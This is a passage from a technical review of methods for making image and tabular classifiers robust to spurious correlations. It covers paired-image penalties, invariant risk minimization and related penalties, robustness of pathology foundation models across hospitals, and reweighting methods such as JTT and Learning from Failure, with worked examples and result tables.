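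The assumption fails if the object changes between the two measurements. Suppose a patient with pneumonia has two chest X-rays a month apart on different machines, and recovers in between. A model trained to ignore everything that differs between these images would learn to ignore pneumonia.

Scanning one slide twice avoids this problem if the scans are well aligned and show the same preparation. *UWarp* (2025), which presents a tool for aligning repeat scans, uses only scans with the same stain to minimize biological differences.

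Edited images can also differ from the originals in more than the intended feature. In *Invariance Pair Guidance*, Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025) used an image generator to change the sex of people in CelebA photographs for a model that recognises blond hair. Some edits also changed the hair colour, skin tone or head position, and others failed to change the sex. The researchers discarded these failures, but the remaining edits still contained some artefacts.

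Two images with the same label are not necessarily an invariant pair. Two waterbirds may differ in their bills or feet, features a model needs to tell waterbirds from landbirds.

### Penalising different answers within a pair

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, propose a method called *CoRe* (conditional variance regularization). It adds a penalty to the usual loss when a model scores images of the same object differently:

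minimise over θ: average loss + λ × (1/m) Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − μⱼ)².

Here set j contains nⱼ images of one object with the same label, and the inner sum runs over those images. The model's score for an image is f(xᵢ), the average score in the set is μⱼ, and m is the number of sets. An unmatched image forms its own set and adds nothing to the penalty.

Suppose a model scores a bird 3 when it's shown on water and 1 when it's shown on land. The average is 2, so this pair contributes (1² + 1²)/2 = 1 to the penalty. If the scores were 2.2 and 1.8, it would contribute only 0.04. The penalty doesn't apply to differences between birds, so the model can still score waterbirds high and landbirds low.

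Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove a guarantee for logistic regression when the irrelevant features affect the image linearly. With a very strong penalty and enough data, CoRe approaches the lowest possible worst-case loss under arbitrarily large shifts in those features, whereas ordinary training has infinite worst-case loss. The proof requires at least as many repeated observations as irrelevant dimensions.

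The table shows accuracy in four of their tests, first on images like the training data and then on images where the spurious correlation had changed.

| Task | Spurious feature | Pairs or sets | Ordinary training | CoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses or no glasses | Image quality | Photographs of the same person | 98%, 35% | 87%, 72% |
| Child or adult, as stick figures | Amount of movement | 50 pairs showing the same figure | 97%, 59% | 96%, 91% |
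| Man or woman | Glasses | Photographs of the same person | 98%, 61% | 94%, 76% |
| Horse or elephant | Colour | 250 elephants with greyscale copies | 76%, 48% | 70%, 70% |

CoRe did better in every test when the correlation changed, and worse when it did not.

The glasses test also shows that pairing images can work better when you identify the spurious feature and vary only that. Photographs of one person differ in pose, lighting and much else besides image quality. When Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen instead paired each photograph with a copy at a different compression level, accuracy on the changed images rose from 72% to 87%. Adding the copies as ordinary training examples did not help, because they were all low-quality images of people with glasses and so preserved the correlation.

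In the test with men and women, the researchers also tried penalising variation among all images with the same label. This did not improve accuracy on the changed images, so CoRe needed the information about which photographs showed the same person. CoRe's accuracy on the changed images was lower when all the repeated photographs showed men (64%) than when half showed women (76%).

Pairs can also help when the training set is small and correlations arise by chance. In training on about 290 photographs of ten people, CoRe raised accuracy at detecting glasses on new people by 2 to 7 points, depending on which ten people were chosen.

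### Removing the directions in which pairs differ

*GRIT* (geometric robustness invariant training) uses the pairs before it trains the classifier. Bai and colleagues apply it to the output of a fixed, pretrained network, which describes each image by a list of numbers:

1. Subtract one image's list from the other's in each of the k pairs, to get a difference δ.
2. Compute the covariance of the differences, (1/k) Σ δδᵀ.
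3. Find the r directions in which the differences are largest. These are the leading eigenvectors of the covariance.
4. Remove those directions from every image's list by projection, and train a classifier on what remains.

Suppose each image has only two numbers and three pairs give the differences (2, 0), (2, 0.2) and (−2, 0.2). The covariance has three distinct entries:

- first coordinate: (4 + 4 + 4)/3 = 4
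- second coordinate: (0 + 0.04 + 0.04)/3 = 0.027
- product of the two: (0 + 0.4 − 0.4)/3 = 0

The products cancel, so the direction of greatest variation is exactly the first coordinate. With r = 1, GRIT sets that coordinate to zero, so an image at (5, 1.3) moves to (0, 1.3). A classifier trained on the projected data cannot respond to the first coordinate, but it can still respond to the small differences of 0.2 in the second.

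For a linear classifier with weights w₁ and w₂, penalising the squared difference in score within these pairs would add

λ(4w₁² + 0.027w₂²).

This penalty is 150 times as strong on w₁ as on w₂, but it shrinks both. If the second coordinate is a core feature that differs only because of measurement noise, a large λ weakens a useful signal. GRIT removes the first coordinate completely and does not constrain w₂.

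### Coverage and precision

A collection of pairs needs *coverage*, meaning that it includes every kind of irrelevant variation the classifier might use. A thousand pairs that change only the background give no information about a photographer's name tag. If GRIT removes too few directions, the classifier can still use the spurious ones that remain. If it does, some shifts make its loss arbitrarily large.

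The collection also needs *precision*, meaning that the removed directions should not contain core features. Individual pairs can be imperfect. GRIT still finds exactly the right directions if, across the whole collection, relevant and irrelevant differences are uncorrelated and the weakest irrelevant direction varies more than the strongest relevant one.

Suppose patients have two scans on different machines while their disease gets worse, and that the first coordinate reflects the machine and the second the severity of the disease. If everyone is scanned on the old machine first, every difference between a patient's two scans might be (2, 1). The leading direction is then (2, 1), a mixture of machine and disease. After GRIT removes it, the remainder is proportional to 2 × severity − machine, so the classifier's input still depends on the machine, even with more pairs of the same kind.

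If half the patients are scanned on the new machine first, their differences are (−2, 1). The products now cancel across the two groups, and the leading direction reflects only the machine's effect. A team that cannot take both scans at the same time should therefore vary which machine comes first. This works only if the disease changes the images less than the machine does, because otherwise GRIT removes the disease signal first.

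### What the error depends on

Bai and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected loss in a new setting. The bound is the training loss of the best classifier that uses only stable features, plus three terms. The first arises if the core features themselves become more or less common, the second if GRIT removes too many directions, and the third because GRIT estimates the directions from a limited number of noisy pairs.

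Once there are more pairs than feature dimensions, this last error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so quadrupling the pairs halves it. It grows with the noise in the pairs relative to their variation in the irrelevant direction where they vary least. Adding variation in a direction that the pairs already cover well therefore doesn't help if they barely vary in another irrelevant direction.

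The bound assumes that the stable information lies in a linear subspace of the network's output, and that the pair noise averages to zero and is equally strong in all directions. It also assumes unlimited labelled data. Bai and colleagues note that the bound shows what the error depends on but cannot be used to certify a particular model.

They tested these predictions on digits with two colour cues, whose directions they knew. Each cue matched the label 95% of the time in training and was reversed in the test.

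| Pairs | Variation in the weaker cue, relative to the stronger | GRIT | Penalty on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1/64 | 3.4% | – |
| 64 | Equal | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| 256 | Equal | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| 4,096 | Equal | 80.0% | 71.4% |

A classifier with the true directions removed scored 80.3%, so 4,096 pairs were nearly enough to match it. With only 64 pairs, the penalty did slightly better than GRIT, because a soft penalty can do less damage than removing badly estimated directions.

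### Results on images

For coloured digits, Bai and colleagues used 256 pairs, each showing the same digit in red and green. For Waterbirds, they made 240 pairs, each showing the same bird on land and water. The Waterbirds pairs replaced the 240 original exceptions in the training set, and they trained every method on the same pictures, so any gain from these pairs comes from knowing which pictures are paired. The table shows test accuracy for the digits and worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds.

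| Dataset and training method | Without pair information | With a penalty | With GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ordinary training | 17.0% | 57.2% | 67.9% |
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 52.7% | 66.8% | 70.1% |
| Waterbirds, Group DRO | 79.8% | 81.7% | 81.9% |

GRIT improved the average result of all eight training methods tested on each dataset, and it beat the penalty in 15 of the 16 comparisons. But Group DRO without pair information did better on Waterbirds than ordinary training with GRIT. A developer who already has reliable group labels gains much less from pairs. These scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones for Waterbirds, because the pretrained network stayed fixed.

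UrbanCars shows why coverage matters. The task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and an object beside the car match the label 95% of the time in training. All the GRIT models had 256 pairs.

| Pairs | Accuracy when only the background is misleading | Accuracy when only the object is misleading | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 45.4% | 76.0% | 20.4% |
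| Background changes | 88.5% | 68.4% | 56.7% |
| Object changes | 53.9% | 94.1% | 43.8% |
| 128 of each kind | 79.1% | 85.1% | 71.9% |

Pairs that changed only the background made the model more vulnerable to a misleading object than ordinary training did. With the same number of pairs, combining both kinds gave the best worst-group accuracy. Increasing the number of pairs to 4,096 raised it to 77.4%.

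Real features are also more complicated than those in the two-number example. In the pretrained network's output, it took 151 directions to account for 90% of the variation caused by changing the background, and 166 to do the same for the object. The main background and object directions overlapped strongly.

All of these results relied on extra information to choose settings, such as how many directions to remove. Bai and colleagues used group labels in the validation data for Waterbirds and UrbanCars, and an environment with different colour statistics for the digits. When they instead weighted the UrbanCars validation groups by their frequency in training, worst-group accuracy with both kinds of pair fell from 71.9% to 51.7%, only slightly above the 49.3% for background pairs alone. With the same weighting, the penalty method reached only about 30%, because validation nearly always selected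 the weakest penalty.

Developers can use the pairs without naming the spurious feature, but they may have to name it to tune the model. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest avoiding this in CoRe by using the strongest penalty that does not considerably increase the validation loss. Developers could also hold back some pairs and measure how often the model's answers differ within them. This would test only the kinds of variation the pairs contain, and a model that always gave the same answer would pass, so developers would also need to check accuracy.

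### Correcting the whole network during training

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (IPG) trains the whole network, so it can change which features the network learns. It assumes the developer has a set of pairs about 3% the size of the training data. Each round of training has two steps.

The *corrective step* makes the network treat the two images in a pair alike. It compares how much each internal feature contributes to each class's score, not just the total. Suppose one image gets 3 points from the bird and 1 from the water, while its partner gets 2 from the bird and 2 from the trees. The contributions differ even though both totals are 4. The step also keeps images with different labels at least a fixed distance apart, because otherwise the network could meet the first requirement by treating all images alike.

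The *task step* is the usual update from the labelled examples, but its length depends on how often the two images in a pair get different answers. If this share reaches a threshold τ, IPG shortens the task step to α times the length of the corrective step. For example, with τ = 10% and α = 0.1, if 20 of 128 pairs (16%) get different answers, the task step is a tenth as long as the corrective step. Below the threshold, it can be up to twice as long.

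Surner and colleagues prove that the correction error falls at every step while the share is above the threshold. Their proof assumes that the error is a smooth, convex function of the network's parameters and that the steps are small enough. In real networks the error is not convex, so the guarantee applies at best near a local minimum.

The Waterbirds training set in their experiments had no exceptions, so reweighting groups could not have helped. The table gives overall test accuracy for the digits and worst-group accuracy for the other two datasets.

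| Dataset | Pairs, as a share of the training data | Ordinary training | IPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 1,208 (3.2%) | 16.1% | 72.8% |
| Waterbirds without exceptions | 124 (2.6%) | 37.9% | 86.3% |
| CelebA, with AI-edited pairs | 1,208 (0.7%) | 47.8% | 74.7% |

On Waterbirds, IPG reached 83.9% with only 40 pairs, while the best competing method, which uses language to direct the model's attention, reached 56.7%. The digits result is close to the 73.1% reached by a network that was trained on greyscale images and so could not rely on colour.

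The result for CelebA was weaker and varied more, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points across ten runs. Group DRO, which uses group labels, reached 88.9% in the same comparison. Surner and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the edited pairs, because sex and hairstyle are hard to change separately.

Giving priority to the correction seems to matter more than switching it on and off. Applying the task loss and a loss for differences within pairs one after the other, without adjusting the step lengths, gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.1% on Waterbirds. Keeping the task step short throughout gave 86.1%, almost the same as the full method. On CelebA, the switch added about four points, which is less than the variation between runs.

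IPG takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training if each round uses as many pairs as labelled examples. Using a quarter as many pairs per round reduces this to about 1.5 times, and accuracy changed by less than a point on all three datasets.

Surner and colleagues also used outside knowledge to choose IPG's settings. They used worst-group validation accuracy for Waterbirds and CelebA, and held-out images from the test environment for the digits.

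Finally, they tested how much the quality of the pairs matters. On the coloured digits, pairing each digit with an exact recoloured copy gave 72.8% accuracy, pairing it with a similar digit gave 67.2%, and pairing it with a random example of the same digit gave 62.6%. Imperfect matches can still help a lot. But they found the similar digits using a network trained on greyscale images, so even the matching relied on knowing that colour was irrelevant.

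## Using data from several sites, instruments or times

Measuring the same object twice is often impractical. Developers more often have data on different patients from several hospitals, with a record of where each patient came from. Several methods can learn from such data by treating each hospital as an environment. They assume that the core features predict the label in the same way in every environment, while the relation between the spurious features and the label changes.

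With such records, a developer can tell the two worlds of coloured digits apart by checking which feature's match rate stays the same across environments. In the shape world it is shape's, at 75%, and in the colour world it is colour's, at 85%. The other feature's rate differs by ten points between the environments, which is easy to detect with 1,000 pictures in each because the standard error of each percentage is then at most 1.5 points.

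### Testing every combination of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this check into a procedure for data with named columns, called *invariant causal prediction*:

1. List every subset of the features, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, test whether the label depends on it in the same way in all environments. In the linear version, the regression coefficients and the spread of the errors must match.
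3. Return only the features that belong to every subset that passed.

If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, then the procedure returns only core features with at least 95% probability. This is because the full set of core features is one of the subsets tested, and if it passes, any feature common to all passing subsets must be a core feature.

This guarantee holds no matter how similar the environments are, but the procedure may return no features. With a single environment, the empty subset always passes, so no feature can belong to every passing subset. The procedure also returns no features in the shape world, because the label is 1 half the time in both environments and the empty subset therefore passes along with shape. If 70% of the shapes in the second environment were ones, the label would be 1 in 60% of cases there, so the empty subset would fail and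 the procedure would return shape. It therefore helps if the core features vary between environments.

The environments may differ in anything except how the label arises from its direct causes. A hospital that defines pneumonia differently would violate this condition. The number of subsets of columns is also a problem, since 20 columns have more than a million. The method is unsuitable for images because a single pixel is neither a core feature nor a spurious one.

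### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, extended the idea to features that a network learns from raw inputs. IRM looks for a representation Φ for which one classifier w is the best possible in every environment at once:

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w must also minimise Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) in each environment e separately.

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. This is hard to solve, because each condition contains an optimisation problem of its own. The practical version treats the whole network as Φ, multiplies its output by a number w, and fixes w at 1:

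minimise over Φ: Σₑ { Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × [dRᵉ(w × Φ)/dw at w = 1]² }.

The derivative shows whether scaling the model's scores up or down would reduce the loss in that environment. If so, the model is underconfident or overconfident there.

In the shape world, let the features and the label be −1 or 1 and the loss be the squared error. For a model that outputs a × colour, the derivative is 2a(a − ρ), where ρ is the average of colour × label. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so ρ is 0.6 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Only a = 0 makes both derivatives zero. The average of shape × label is 0.5 in both environments, so the model 0.5 × shape has no penalty.

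Without the penalty, the model 0.7 × colour has a lower average loss than 0.5 × shape (0.51 compared with 0.75). The colour model's derivatives are 0.14 and −0.14, so its total penalty is about 0.039λ. Summed over the two environments, the losses differ by 0.48, so λ has to exceed about 12 before the shape model has the lower penalised loss.

A model with a penalty of zero can still use the spurious feature. Suppose the core feature matches the label 90% of the time and the two features are independent once the label is fixed. The model 0.625 × core + 0.331 × spurious then has essentially no penalty in any environment, however often the spurious feature matches the label. If the spurious feature matches more than about 71% of the time in training, this model also has a lower loss than the best model that uses only the core feature. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021)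 reports failures of the practical version on coloured digits, most clearly when colour was the core feature.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. According to *Fishr* (2021), the settings for the original experiment on coloured digits came from 50 random trials and included a λ of about 91,000, which took effect only after 190 training steps. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) found that the original version worked only if λ jumped at roughly step 200 to 300. With batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal activations, the timing no longer mattered.

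### Two simpler penalties

*Risk extrapolation* (REx), which *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing* (2025) describes as a follow-up to IRM, changes the penalty. A common form penalises differences in the losses themselves:

minimise over θ: Σₑ Rᵉ(θ) + β × (variance of Rᵉ(θ) across environments).

In the shape world, copying the colour gives error rates of 0.20 and 0.10 in the two environments, with a variance of 0.0025. Copying the shape gives 0.25 in both environments, with no variance. The error rates add up to 0.30 for colour and 0.50 for shape, so β, the weight on the variance, has to exceed 80 before copying the shape gives the lower total.

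This penalty assumes that the core features predict equally well everywhere, which is false if some hospitals have noisier labels. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the label equals the core feature plus noise. The noise has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the correct model's squared errors are also 10 and 20. A variance penalty penalizes the model for this difference, but IRM does not, because rescaling its predictions would not reduce its error in either environment.

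*Anchor regression* is for linear models. It splits the squared error into differences within environments and differences between them:

minimise over b: (average squared distance of each error from its environment's mean error) + γ × (average squared mean error of the environments).

With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. Suppose a model's errors average +2 at one hospital and −2 at another of the same size, and the within-hospital part of its loss is 9. Its total loss is 9 + 2² = 13. A second model has mean errors of +1 and −1 and a within-hospital part of 14, so its total is 14 + 1² = 15, and the first model is better by ordinary least squares. With γ = 4, the totals are 9 + 4 × 2² = 25 and 14 + 4 × 1² = 18, so the second model is better.

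If the environments add shifts to the variables in a linear system, the fitted model has the lowest worst-case error for shifts up to √γ times as large as those in training (twice as large when γ = 4). A developer can set γ from an estimate of how different future hospitals will be. The guarantee covers only shifts in directions in which the training hospitals differ.

### Making the features look alike at every site

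*Distribution matching* requires the features themselves to have the same distribution at every site. CORAL, for example, matches their means and covariances across sites, while adversarial methods train a second network to predict the site from the features and adjust the features until that network can't. This removes much of the information that identifies the hospital, but it can also remove real differences between patients.

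This limits accuracy in the same way as requiring equal shares of "waterbird" answers on land and water. If hospitals A and B have the same number of patients, but 40% are ill at A and 4% at B, a model that meets the requirement can be at most 82% accurate.

Matching the features separately among the sick and the healthy avoids this limit. It assumes that the disease looks the same everywhere, whereas IRM assumes that the same appearance means the same risk everywhere. These assumptions can conflict when disease rates vary. Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones at both hospitals. A patient with the shadow has an 84% chance of being sick at hospital A but only 25% at hospital B. IRM would treat the shadow as unstable, although it is a real sign of disease. Reweighting each hospital's patients to the same disease rate before applying IRM solves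 this, because the shadow then implies the same risk at both.

### How many environments are enough

Arjovsky and colleagues prove for linear models that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if there are at least

d − r + d/r

sufficiently different training environments. Here d is the number of input dimensions and r the number that the representation keeps. With d = 100 and r = 10, this requires 100 environments. With r = 50, it requires 52. They call the result pessimistic, because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

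In the worst case, IRM can need at least as many environments as there are spurious dimensions, even in a simple model. With fewer environments, several unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier proof of this requirement by Rosenfeld and others.

For example, suppose a tissue image has two spurious features, tint and sharpness, with equal and independent noise. At the first hospital, tint averages 3 for tumours and −3 for normal tissue, while sharpness averages 1 and −1. At the second hospital, tint averages 1 and −1, while sharpness averages 3 and −3. Each feature's averages differ between the hospitals, but the sum of the two features averages 4 for tumours and −4 for normal tissue at both, so the sum looks like a core feature. If tint averaged 2 and sharpness averaged 3 for tumours at a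 third hospital, the sum would average 5 there, which would show that it is spurious too.

*Iterative feature matching* needs far fewer environments under a different assumption. It divides the environments into small batches. In each round it keeps as many dimensions as possible whose means and covariances, given the label, match across a new batch. Spurious features that happen to match in one batch probably won't match in the next. Each round removes a constant fraction of the remaining spurious dimensions, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions. If each round halved them, ten rounds would reduce 1,024 to one.

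The proof by Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues assumes unlimited data from each environment and spurious features whose covariances vary randomly between environments. Under these assumptions, ordinary training and IRM can still fail unless there are more environments than spurious dimensions. The researchers also mention a method that needs only a constant number of environments, but they consider it too dependent on their model of the data to be useful. A developer therefore can't tell how many hospitals are needed without first deciding how they are likely to differ.

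Comparing environments, however many there are, can't reveal a spurious feature that has the same relation to the label in all of them, so none of the penalties applies to it. For example, if every training hospital uses a portable scanner for its sickest patients, the scanner's traces in the images are associated with severe illness at every hospital. Adding one hospital with different equipment and routines is therefore better than adding several that resemble those already in the data.

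### When only the time or place is known

Many datasets have no column for the environment but do record when or where each example came from. ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, uses such a record Z to divide the data. It trains three parts together:

- A *partition function* assigns each example to one of K environments, using only Z. It looks for the division that makes the current features appear as unstable as possible.
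- A separate classifier for each environment learns to predict the label from those features as well as it can.
- The main model learns features and a shared classifier with a low loss, while keeping the shared classifier almost as good as the separate ones.

In symbols, the main model minimises, and the partition function and separate classifiers maximise,

R(w, Φ) + λ Σₖ [Rₖ(w, Φ) − Rₖ(wₖ, Φ)].

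Suppose colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time before 2020 and 90% afterwards. Partitioning the data by year lets the separate classifiers weight colour differently in each period. This lowers their loss and creates a penalty, which the main model can avoid by using shape.

Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds exactly the core features if two conditions hold, along with some technical assumptions:

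1. Once the core features are known, no division based on Z gives further information about the label.
2. For each spurious feature, some division based on Z changes its relation to the label.

Both conditions are also necessary. The method can discard core features if the first fails and keep spurious ones if the second fails. For example, the date of an X-ray would violate the first condition if pneumonia were more common in winter and the X-ray left some doubt about the diagnosis. Z should not be a cause or an effect of the label, so choosing it requires some knowledge of how the data arose.

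The table shows results on new data. For house prices, the figures are squared errors, so lower is better.

| Task | Record used by ZIN | Ordinary training | ZIN | IRM with given environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, worst environment | Time | 57.3% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| House prices, worst period | Year built | 0.670 | 0.482 | 0.682 |
| Smiling, with sex as the spurious feature, worst accuracy | Seven other facial attributes | 47.6% | 67.3% | 75.0% |
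| Type of land cover, accuracy in Africa | Latitude and longitude | 58.3% | 66.1% | – |

On house prices, ZIN did better than IRM trained on data divided by hand into five ten-year periods, so an obvious division isn't always the best one. On the smiling task, ZIN given only one facial attribute did no better than ordinary training. On land cover, replacing location with climate data lowered ZIN's accuracy to 62.5%. Climate helps determine what grows in a place, so it violates the first condition.

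### Ordinary training is hard to beat

In 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed, a set of image benchmarks with several environments each, and compared many of these methods under the same tuning rules. Ordinary training with well-chosen settings did better than many of them. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes similar results on WILDS, a collection of shifts from real applications, and in federated learning, where sites train a shared model without pooling their data.

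These results are consistent with the theory, whose guarantees require conditions that a benchmark may not meet. The benchmark may have too few environments, or its environments may not differ in the features that change at test time. Lin and colleagues also cite work that attributes IRM's weak results with large networks largely to overfitting. Like Group DRO, IRM loses its effect once a network has memorised its training examples. A developer should therefore tune ordinary training carefully first, and adopt an invariance penalty only if it does better on a site not used for training or tuning.

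Since then, large pretrained networks have become a starting point for building models. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* examines how much of the performance gap between hospitals a better representation closes by itself, and how much still requires a method that enforces invariance. Research on cancer pathology partly answers this question.

### Hospitals and scanners in cancer pathology

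Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in different ways. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) measured how the scanner affects models that find dividing cells in breast tumours. Models trained on images from the same scanner as the test images had an average F1 score of 0.683, compared with 0.325 for models trained on images from one other scanner. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found that performance fell in 11 of 14 comparisons, with the largest losses for MRI and the smallest for CT.

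Pathology *foundation models* train on very large collections of unlabelled tissue images, often from many hospitals. Other developers then train small classifiers on the features these models produce. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on such varied data stops the features from revealing which hospital an image came from. A linear classifier could use the features to tell two Dutch hospitals apart almost perfectly.

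They then trained linear classifiers to detect tumours in 30,000 small patches of tissue, half from each hospital. In training, the share of patches with tumour ranged from 50% at both hospitals to 100% at one and 0% at the other. In the test set, all the tumours came from the second hospital and all the normal tissue from the first. Accuracy was above 90% with equal shares in training, considerably lower with shares of 83% and 17%, and worse than guessing with shares of 100% and 0%.

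The features contained the hospital's signature in every case, but it did little harm when tumours were equally common at both hospitals. Balancing the data was more effective than *stain normalization*, which adjusts each image's colours to a common standard. Normalization helped when tumours were more common at one hospital, but accuracy stayed far below that achieved with balanced data. After normalization, the linear classifier still identified the hospital correctly more than 97% of the time for most models.

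de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, compared ten models by a *robustness index*. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar features. The index divides the number of these neighbours with the same type of cancer by the number from the same hospital. If 30 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the hospital, it is 0.75. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. From the features of Phikon-v2, which scored 0.74, a classifier identified the hospital 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time.

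Recent pathology foundation models still encode which hospital an image came from. PathoROB, a benchmark published in June 2026 by the Berlin institute BIFOLD and several partners, contains about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. All 20 foundation models tested had robustness deficits, and the hospital could be predicted from their features with 88% to 98% accuracy. Larger models trained on more varied data did better. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models on three benchmarks and found that the rankings largely agreed, so developers can use them to choose a model. Accuracy is a poor substitute, because *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* found that it only partly tracks robustness to staining.

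#### Correcting the features instead of the colours

Murchan, Ó Broin and colleagues (2024), in *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications*, corrected the features that a network extracts from each image. Their method, ComBat, comes from genetics. It assumes that each site adds a constant γ to a feature and multiplies its spread by δ. If α is the feature's overall average, the corrected value is

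(value − α − γ)/δ + α.

For example, if the average is 5 and a site adds 2 and doubles the spread, a value of 11 becomes (11 − 5 − 2)/2 + 5 = 7.

The table shows how well a classifier could identify the source site of colon cancer slides, as an AUC.

| Network that extracted the features | No correction | Stain normalization | ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.887 |
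| ResNet50, trained on tissue | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.506 |
| CTransPath, trained on tissue | 0.970 | 0.969 | 0.580 |

ComBat reduced identification of the site to about chance for the two networks trained on tissue. It had much less effect for the network trained on photographs, perhaps because the site affected combinations of features, which ComBat does not correct.

With CTransPath, the AUC for predicting microsatellite instability, a genetic marker that helps doctors choose treatment, was 0.667 before correction with ComBat and 0.669 afterwards. The AUC for patients' race, which correlated strongly with the site, fell from 0.835 to 0.471. The AUC for mutations in the gene KRAS, which also correlated with the site, fell from 0.598 to 0.521. The drop for KRAS may mean that the model had been using the site as a shortcut, but ComBat is a form of distribution matching, so it may also have removed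 real differences between the sites' patients.

ComBat clearly hides the site, but a test on slides from another collection did not show that it makes predictions more accurate at a new hospital. ComBat raised the AUC for one mutation from 0.622 to 0.691, but lowered it for KRAS from 0.603 to 0.522 and for microsatellite instability from 0.853 to 0.815. With only 104 patients, all these differences were well within the margins of error.

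Developers can also retrain the foundation model itself. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) raised the average score of ten models on PathoROB's robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87 and also improved accuracy on other tasks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) recommends using matched scans of the same tissue for this retraining.

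A few examples from the new conditions may help as much. In *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024), adding even a small fraction of data from the target hospital to the training set quickly improved performance there. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found some foundation models fairly robust on soft-tissue tumours, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied staining. Before using a model at a new hospital, a team should therefore label some of that hospital's slides, train on some of them and keep the rest, from different patients, for the final test.

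## Relying on assumptions about how shortcuts are learned

At level 5, the developer has no record of the spurious feature, no expert, no pairs and no environments. The developer must instead rely on an assumption about training, usually that a network learns the spurious feature before the core one. Papers often describe these methods, accurately, as needing no group labels for the training data, but each method works only where its assumption holds.

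### Treating mistakes as signs of the spurious feature

*Just Train Twice* (2021) introduced the simplest of these methods, known as JTT:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but only briefly.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second network in which each listed example counts λ times.

If the first network uses only the background of the 1,000 bird photographs, it misclassifies only the 20 exceptions. With λ = 49, each group of ten exceptions counts as 490 photographs, the same as each large group. Group labels would have given the same balance, but here nobody recorded the backgrounds. However, the developer has to choose λ and when to stop training the first network. If it trains long enough to memorise every photograph, it makes no mistakes, so the list of mistakes is empty.

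*Learning from Failure* (2020) (LfF) trains both networks at the same time. Let p be the probability that the biased network gives to the correct label. Instead of the usual loss, −log p, this network minimises

(1 − p^q)/q, where q is between 0 and 1.

The gradient of this loss is the usual one multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence, while one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The biased network therefore learns mostly from examples it already classifies well, which strengthens whatever rule it picked up first. The second network weights each example by

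biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + second network's loss),

with the usual loss for both. If the second network gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, an example with p = 0.1 gets a weight of 0.77 and one with p = 0.95 gets 0.07. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "be different" supervision, because it pushes the second model away from the first.

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL, 2020) works in two stages. As *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) explains, the first stage gives every training example a probability of belonging to one of two environments and adjusts these probabilities until the biased model violates the invariance condition as much as possible. The second stage runs a method such as IRM on the resulting environments.

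In the coloured digits, colour matches the label 85% of the time and shape 75%. If the biased model uses colour, the extreme division puts the digits whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour then matches the label 100% of the time in the first environment and 0% in the second, while shape matches it 75% of the time in both, so IRM keeps shape. Chen and colleagues divide graphs in a similar way, separating those that a helper model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. They then look for the part that graphs with the same label share across the two sets.

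### When the first model has learned the core feature

Suppose the first model has learned shape instead. JTT then lists the 25% of digits whose shape doesn't match the label. If each of these counts three times, shape matches the label in only half of the weighted data, while colour still matches in 85%. Training therefore pushes the second network to rely on colour alone. Puli and colleagues point out that reweighting by such a model's mistakes changes the relation between the core feature and the label, which is the relation that should be preserved.

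Mistakes on unclear photographs cause a similar problem. The classifier that uses only the bird gets about 50 of the 1,000 photographs wrong. The bird is hidden in all of these, and 49 have the usual background. With λ = 49, photographs of hidden birds rise from 10% to 74% of the total weight. The background is the only clue to the bird in these photographs, so JTT would train the second network to use it.

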